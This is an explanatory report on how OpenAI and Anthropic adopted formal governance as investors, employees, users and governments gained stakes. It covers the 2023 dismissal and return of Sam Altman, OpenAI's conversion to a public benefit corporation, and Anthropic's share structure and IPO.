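# How AI companies adopted formal governance and management as more people acquired a stake in them, and the criticism this drew

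## What professionalization means and who acquired a stake in AI companies

Professionalization is a company's shift from founder control and informal habits to hired managers, written procedures, independent directors and outside checks. Most companies that grow large go through some version of it. The developers of advanced AI did so quickly and amid unusual public argument, partly because some had promised to serve a public purpose alongside profit or ahead of it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Within a few years both companies had many stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim on a company or affected by what it does, including investors, employees, customers, governments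 and the public.

### What changes when a company professionalizes

A startup's founders typically make decisions by talking to each other. They hire people they know, keep the accounts to themselves, and fill most board seats with themselves and their friends. The board is the group of directors that appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Outside investors are usually the first to change this arrangement. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the normal deal with venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. The firms get board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Once they control the board, they can hire and fire senior managers, approve pay and budgets, and steer decisions such as a sale of the company. Independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have other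 significant ties to it, tend to join later.

The company also hires executives from outside, perhaps a finance chief or a head of sales who has done the job at a bigger firm. Written procedures replace the founder's decisions about who may sign a contract, who approves a product release and where an employee can take a complaint. An outside accounting firm audits the books, so investors need not rely on the managers' word.

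Companies disclose the most at an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. A US company must then publish a prospectus, on Form S-1, that describes its business to buyers, including details that a private company can generally keep to itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) ran to over 400 pages (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It disclosed that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue, and that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules or terms of service (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

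### Running, owning and controlling a company

The people who run a company make its daily decisions. Its owners hold shares, which give them a claim on its profits and on the price if someone buys it. Whoever controls its votes decides who sits on the board. When a company consists of only two founders, they fill all three roles, so nobody needs to tell the roles apart.

As a company grows, ownership, control and management often pass to different people. At the software company NetScaler, an example that Fan and Nguyen take from a court case, the founder ended up with 3% of the company while the venture firm Sequoia had 60%. Altman was running OpenAI in November 2023 when its board, which he did not control, dismissed him and then reinstated him within days. By contrast, Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no claim on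 profits. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with a claim on profits but almost no votes.

A founder-led company is one whose founders still run it. They may or may not also have founder control, the legal power to decide shareholder votes or choose directors. Stock exchanges have a related category, the controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Exchanges exempt these companies from some governance rules, and Anthropic counts as one on Nasdaq.

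Once different people run a company, own it and hold its voting rights, its managers may not serve the people who depend on it, and they usually know more than anyone who might object. Economists call this the agency problem. For example, a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales may release a product before the tests are complete. Shareholders and customers, who never saw the test results, suffer the consequences later.

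The usual legal answer is fiduciary duty, which requires directors to act loyally and carefully for the company or, in a charity, for its purpose. A director who also owns a data-center firm may not steer the company's contracts to that firm on terms that are bad for the company. On a charity's board, the same director could not sacrifice the charity's purpose to give investors a better return.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If its directors held back a profitable model over a safety worry, they could defend the lost revenue as part of that balance. They could also defend releasing the model, because they don't have to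 put the public purpose first.

Dual-class shares differ only in how many votes they carry, usually to keep founders in control. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founder can outvote all the other shareholders by 100 to 90.

OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a separate body with power over the board, which is rarer. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

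### Why the founders needed other people's money

Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations, even in the millions, could not pay for the most advanced models. A developer has to pay for chips, electricity and staff long before a model earns anything, and the model may never earn enough to cover them. Lenders dislike that risk, but investors will accept it for a share of the profits. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment.

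The sums have since grown much larger. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, leaving $21 billion to be covered from other sources.

Anthropic, by contrast, generated $3.9 billion of cash from its operations in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It probably went on to sell shares to the public to pay future bills, since it had already covered its past ones. Tully lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which 70% by value is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes roughly $441 billion regardless of customer demand.

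The argument from cost rests on the assumption that the company must build frontier models itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and that OpenAI wanted to make sure the technology went well for the world. A laboratory content with that role might have stayed small, but one that meant to compete at the frontier could hardly avoid raising outside capital.

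### Who acquired a stake

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion. At the end of March 2026, it closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates*, 2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed $110 billion of that round by February (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The round was also the first to admit retail investors, members of the public investing their own savings.

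Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at an expected valuation of $965 billion (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Its shares began trading on November 19 after an IPO that raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors. Many more people may acquire a stake without choosing to, because index funds and 401(k) plans, which are US workplace retirement accounts, could soon hold the stock (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

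The number of employees also grew. OpenAI had about 700 in November 2023. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) reports roughly 5,000 at Anthropic in June 2026. The source is thin, but its figure is consistent with the $6.6 million of revenue per employee that Fried reports. Many of these employees also own shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

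The growth in users is the easiest to see. More than 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT within two months of its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Anthropic sells more to businesses. The number of its customers paying over $100,000 a year grew from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to its October 2026 prospectus.

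Governments acquired a stake as both regulators and customers. Because OpenAI had been a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could examine whether its restructuring was consistent with its charitable purpose. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. Governments are also customers, and in February 2026 OpenAI included them among those building on its platform.

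These stakes carry very different amounts of power. A retirement saver whose index fund buys Anthropic shares has money at risk but no practical say in how the company is run, while an attorney general can go to court. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic, and they also supply it with computing and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces.

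### Why organizations come to resemble each other

Companies face more demands as they gain stakeholders, but that alone does not explain why they respond with such similar committees, job titles and share structures. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organizations in the same field grow alike even as each tries to improve itself. They believed the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of bureaucracy, and they described three pressures that make organizations more alike.

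Coercive pressure comes from rules and from the conditions that funders attach. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). This gives OpenAI a strong reason to prepare for a listing, and a listed company must have audited accounts and make regular disclosures.

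Mimetic pressure leads managers to copy organizations that seem successful when nobody knows what works. Anthropic's share structure borrows from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Of the 31 technology firms that went public in the US in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of stock. But Anthropic copied these models only in part, and it calls the result "novel".

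Normative pressure comes from trained professionals, who carry the same ideas of good practice from employer to employer. In 2026 OpenAI hired executives from Slack, Google Cloud, ServiceNow and other firms (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). People who learned to sell and plan at large software companies are likely to set up similar sales and planning practices at their next employer.

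DiMaggio and Powell's own example was a nonprofit, New York's public television station WNET, which lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration and brought in consultants. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts that the consultants recommended more control from the top, in part to make the station "seem modern". If DiMaggio and Powell are right, a new committee or a seasoned executive is weak evidence that anyone has restrained a founder, because a company may add either one simply to look serious. But their account fits AI developers imperfectly. Fan and Nguyen chose to study OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI because these companies' structures departed from the startup norm.

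### Two opposing criticisms

Some critics say that the new structures serve investors and weaken the founders' purpose. They fear mission drift, in which another aim, usually profit, gradually replaces a founding purpose, and they think every new investor and every executive hired to increase sales adds to it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier in 2025 that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest over profits, and that its restructuring plan would end that obligation by default. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, in its prospectus, wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

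Other critics say the founders still make the decisions and the governance structures restrain nobody. They point to Altman's return to OpenAI within days of his dismissal, and to Anthropic's warning that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Mowshowitz also makes this complaint, writing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On this view, independent directors, trustees and long public filings add respectability to decisions the same few people would have made anyway.

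## OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates Sam Altman, 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they had the legal power to do without any investor's consent. Four days later OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Both groups of critics can cite the episode as support, since its outcome favored both a founder and the investors.

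### A for-profit company under a charity

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 partly because it freed them from investors. Fan and Nguyen quote Altman telling an interviewer at the time that the founders had no duty to shareholders. He had also proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious.

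In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit limited partnership, OpenAI LP, under its nonprofit, giving investors and employees a claim on profits. OpenAI (2019) promised that the partnership would put the company's Charter, its published principles, ahead of investors' returns, even if investors lost everything. The documents that investors and employees signed began with this commitment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

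OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. As directors of a charity, its board members owed their fiduciary duty to that mission and not to investors.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion in all by early 2023. It got no board seat, but it could veto some decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from a lawsuit Elon Musk later brought against OpenAI, describes an internal memo on the partners' right to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, payouts and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had put in 85% of the partners' money, so none of these could pass without its approval. GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of chief executive. Confino (2023) pointed out at the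 time, in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors did not have to consult even their largest investor.

### How the cap on profits worked

OpenAI called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit.

The University of Michigan put $20 million into that round, so it could receive at most 100 times that, or $2 billion. If its share of the profits had reached $3 billion, the university would have kept $2 billion and the nonprofit would have taken the remaining $1 billion. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* also gives $2 billion as the stake's target value, citing an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

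The cap had no effect below that ceiling. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling computing services anyway.

Later investors negotiated lower caps individually. Altman said in 2021 that new caps were single-digit multiples, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. This fits Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), which reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money. The forum post also relays press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four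 years, so the caps could rise as fast as profits and keep delaying the nonprofit's share.

The cap on investors' returns could not have helped the directors in November 2023, because it did not stop investors from defending what they already had. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Why the directors lost confidence in Altman

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

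Toner and McCauley later testified that nobody had told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to a poorly informed board. Altman answered that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

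The move against Altman began with Sutskever, who testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). When he took them to the independent directors, they asked for supporting screenshots, and he compiled a 52-page memo. On the first page, which a lawyer reads out in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" (quoted by Marketing AI Institute).

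In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She said in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Toner also said that all four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them.

### From dismissal to return

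The four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, November 17, they told Altman he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision at once, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

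On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers set up a new subsidiary to house Altman and anyone who followed him, with the papers ready to file on Monday morning. By then, the directors were reportedly discussing Altman's return under pressure from investors and staff. After the dismissal they also explored a merger with Anthropic, which did not go ahead. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the merger. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were supportive, but Toner has publicly disputed this.

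On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them.

Staff answered on Monday with an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had by then apologized for his part in the dismissal. The remaining three directors held out, and a person close to the talks said they were prepared to find out whether the staff would quit.

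On Tuesday Altman proposed a board made up of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person, and an AI developer without its researchers has little left but rented computers. Ordinarily, staff who threaten to resign together have to find new jobs, and each of them risks being the only one to leave. Microsoft removed most of that risk. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in which the staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions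 for everyone. Microsoft estimated that hiring them all would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had not yet earned.

Employees also had money at stake in OpenAI. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from staff at a price valuing the company at $86 billion. Asplund estimates in *OpenAI governance by force* that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million of profit units to sell. Technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash, so the sale was worth about 26 years of cash pay to an engineer earning that minimum. OpenAI's collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft's estimate covered unearned equity, but it is unclear whether anyone would have paid for the units employees already owned. Employees therefore had a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than just a job with him at Microsoft.

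Thrive, the buyer in that sale, also led the investors working for Altman's return. By Asplund's figures, Khosla Ventures' $50 million investment was worth $4.3 billion on paper, and under the 100-times cap it could never pay more than $5 billion. The firm therefore had much more to lose from a collapse than to gain from further growth. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, publicly called on Shear to quit, and other investors were exploring legal action. Three months later OpenAI completed a deal that valued it at $80 billion or more.

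This doesn't prove that employees signed for the money. Many liked Altman, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" had promised Altman and Brockman their loyalty on the first night. Refusing would also have been awkward when hundreds of colleagues were signing. But loyalty, money and social pressure all gave employees reason to sign, and the directors had nothing comparable to offer.

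The directors could still have let the company fall apart. According to the staff letter, the board had told managers that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". Employees quoted the remark as proof of incompetence. It was a defensible reading of the founding documents, because OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. But it is harder to see what a collapse would have achieved, since most of the researchers would have carried on with similar work at Microsoft, whose directors had no special duty to humanity.

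### The review and the first reforms

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but kept the full report private. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the directors were within their rights, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

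Outsiders could not check this because the summary omitted both the evidence about Altman's candor and the reasons for judging it insufficient. The directors who received the report had taken office in the deal that brought Altman back. Much of what the public now knows came out later through Musk's lawsuit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, still describes the precise dynamics as contested.

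OpenAI announced reforms along with the findings:

- **Directors:** Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the delivery company Instacart, joined the board. Altman regained his own seat.
- **Policies:** The board adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a hotline for whistleblowers.
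- **Committees:** The board added committees, including one on mission and strategy. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee, on which Altman sat until that September.

Altman also gave up personal control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outsiders' money in young AI companies. The hotline let employees reach directors without going through the chief executive. This addressed a weakness, since Sutskever had had to assemble his evidence in secret. The reforms did not change the staff's ability to leave together, which had defeated the old board.

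Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors. On the last day of negotiations, Altman texted candidates' names to Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott replied "strong strong no" to one of them, whom a later GeekWire report on the unredacted messages identified as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had suggested Desmond-Hellmann himself.

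GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". The description fits Greene better than Summers, who joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. Legally it could, but the directors had just seen what Microsoft could do without a vote. Microsoft then pushed for an observer's seat, which let it attend board meetings without voting. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that it gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress". Antitrust regulators were examining the partnership by then.

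### An amateur board

Nadella told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that the directors' handling of the dismissal was "amateur city", and much of their conduct supports him. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare and their largest investor a few minutes' notice. They named two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Murati, signed the letter against them. A more experienced board would probably have secured a successor and asked senior staff for their views before it acted.

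Governance scholars agree in part, but they put more of the blame on the founders. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes a board with little experience that had lost three members and not replaced them. It argues that the founders had "set up" the board to fail by giving one group of directors both a charity and a business to run, and by bringing their quarrels into the boardroom. It also says the independent directors had agreed to oversee a simple nonprofit. This is true of D'Angelo and McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not of Toner, who joined in 2021, two years after the for-profit company began.

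Fan and Nguyen suspect that ideology played a part. They note that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives great weight to the distant future. They also note that D'Angelo was building his own AI chat product. These are fair questions about independence, but they explain the dismissal poorly, because Sutskever started it by complaining about Altman's honesty.

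The directors' secrecy, which looked amateurish, also had a purpose. If Sutskever was right about Altman, consulting Microsoft or the staff would have given Altman time to stop the vote. The directors kept their plan secret to avoid this, and so gave up the chance to win allies beforehand.

### A board that did not explain itself

Altman's defenders say the directors made a grave accusation and never backed it up. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Employees choosing a side that weekend had one vague sentence from the board to weigh against Altman's record, their colleagues and the share sale.

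Later testimony shows that the directors had reasons for dismissing Altman but explained them badly. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and that he was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Yet she had signed the letter for his return, so her signature, and perhaps others, was not a judgment on whether the accusation was true. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the memo had reflected his view at the time. He also put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had no financial motive to damage the company.

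This evidence is limited because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to help their own case. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*), but the trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

The nature of the complaint may also explain some of the board's silence. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single act, had led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026), and a pattern is hard to explain in a press release. By Monday, Sutskever, who had written the main document, was calling for Altman's return. The remaining directors could hardly have published it without asking readers to trust his earlier opinion over his current one.

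### Companies that cannot govern themselves

In an essay in *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had once been cautiously hopeful about OpenAI's structure, but their experience had convinced them that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They called on governments to regulate AI developers.

The events support them on one central point, since investors and employees reversed the directors' most important decision within days, even though OpenAI had done more than almost any company to protect its directors from investor control. Commercial pressure had also been building for some time. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the most-cited goal inside the company was a revenue target of $100 million, and she testified that Altman had called it important for keeping Microsoft's investment.

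The case is weaker as evidence about safety. The directors did not try to stop a dangerous model, so nobody knows whether employees would have revolted against a board that did, and some might have supported it. One badly prepared dismissal also does not show that a well-prepared one would fail. Toner and McCauley could reply that candor and safety are hard to separate, because directors who learn of a major release from Twitter cannot judge whether it is safe. This argument is persuasive, but it supports better reporting to boards as much as it supports regulation.

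Their argument for regulation is strongest on the OpenAI board's greatest weakness, which was that researchers could escape its authority by moving to Microsoft. A law that covered both companies would still have applied to them after the move.

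## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI began planning to replace the structure under which the board had dismissed him. It first proposed that the nonprofit have no role in running the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it settled in October 2025 on a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The Foundation kept strong legal powers, including a veto over the release of dangerous models, but most of the people who hold those powers also sit on the company's board.

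### Why investors wanted the old structure gone

OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and in November 2023 a board with no obligation to them dismissed the chief executive. Investors began to make their funding conditional on a change in OpenAI's structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly reclaim it with interest if OpenAI had not converted within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, reportedly approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI finish restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

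Altman gave his reasons in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May 2025. He wrote that making AI available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. He also argued that capping profits had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That reasoning fits the earliest investors' cap of 100 times their money but fits the later single-digit caps poorly, since a startup can exceed those without dominating its market. Removing the caps was therefore worth a significant amount of money to later investors.

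### The first plan and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" and that the nonprofit hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, estimated from press reports that the nonprofit would have held 9% to 19% of the company (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

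OpenAI could not decide on the conversion alone, because it was a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened a review on October 9, 2024, as soon as news of the plan appeared, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, also investigated.

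In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter asking both officials to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its charitable purpose. Critics argued that the debate should not be about a fair price for the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit existed to make AGI go well and already controlled a leading AGI developer, so in their view it was hard to name a sum of money that would put it in a better position.

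OpenAI gave way on May 5, 2025, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to civic leaders and its talks with the two attorneys general. Hedley, who feared the mission would no longer come ahead of profit, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on the campaign's concerns. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over what "control" would mean.

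### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware announced a parallel one the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, but says it is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The table summarizes the campaign's comparison.

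| | Structure of 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond its shares | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions |
| Special control over AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

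The rule on safety and security is the largest difference between OpenAI and an ordinary PBC. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales. Directors of another PBC could weigh that loss against the public benefit of waiting. If the delay is for safety, OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss, because they can consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On everything else, including lobbying, they have the same discretion as the directors of any PBC.

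The attorneys general also gained continuing oversight. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material weakening of its own rights, and California can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. But California also had its own interests in the deal. The first commitment in its agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

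Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's latest tax filing described its mission without the word "safely", which every earlier filing had contained. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the omission and took it as a warning. The change probably has little legal effect, because the directors' duties come from the certificate of incorporation and the agreements with the states, but it was odd for OpenAI to make it while assuring two attorneys general that safety comes first.

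### Who owns OpenAI

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain shares later on set terms. It will get shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares will be greater the further the price has risen.

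Later funding rounds made the stake more valuable but probably reduced its percentage, because new investors received new shares. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 26% would have been worth about $222 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, which would be between 23% and 24% of that valuation. Many accounts still give the original 26%.

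Critics questioned whether the Foundation received enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the Foundation with more than half the company, because it was giving up its claim on the enormous profits AGI might bring. OpenAI responded by pointing to the warrant.

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the caps would have left the nonprofit $200 billion, while a 26% stake would yield $312 billion. If OpenAI produced $3 trillion, the caps would have left the nonprofit $2 trillion, while the stake would yield $780 billion. The Foundation therefore does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI succeeds moderately and worse if it succeeds spectacularly,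 which was the case the caps were meant for. The warrant makes up part of the difference. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the warrant's terms, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation valued its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

Including those rights, the Foundation had $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

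### Why the Foundation can choose every director

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell itself, or issue other shares that vote on directors, with a few exceptions. In the commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, and they want regulators to make sure that future shareholders know this about the Foundation's control.

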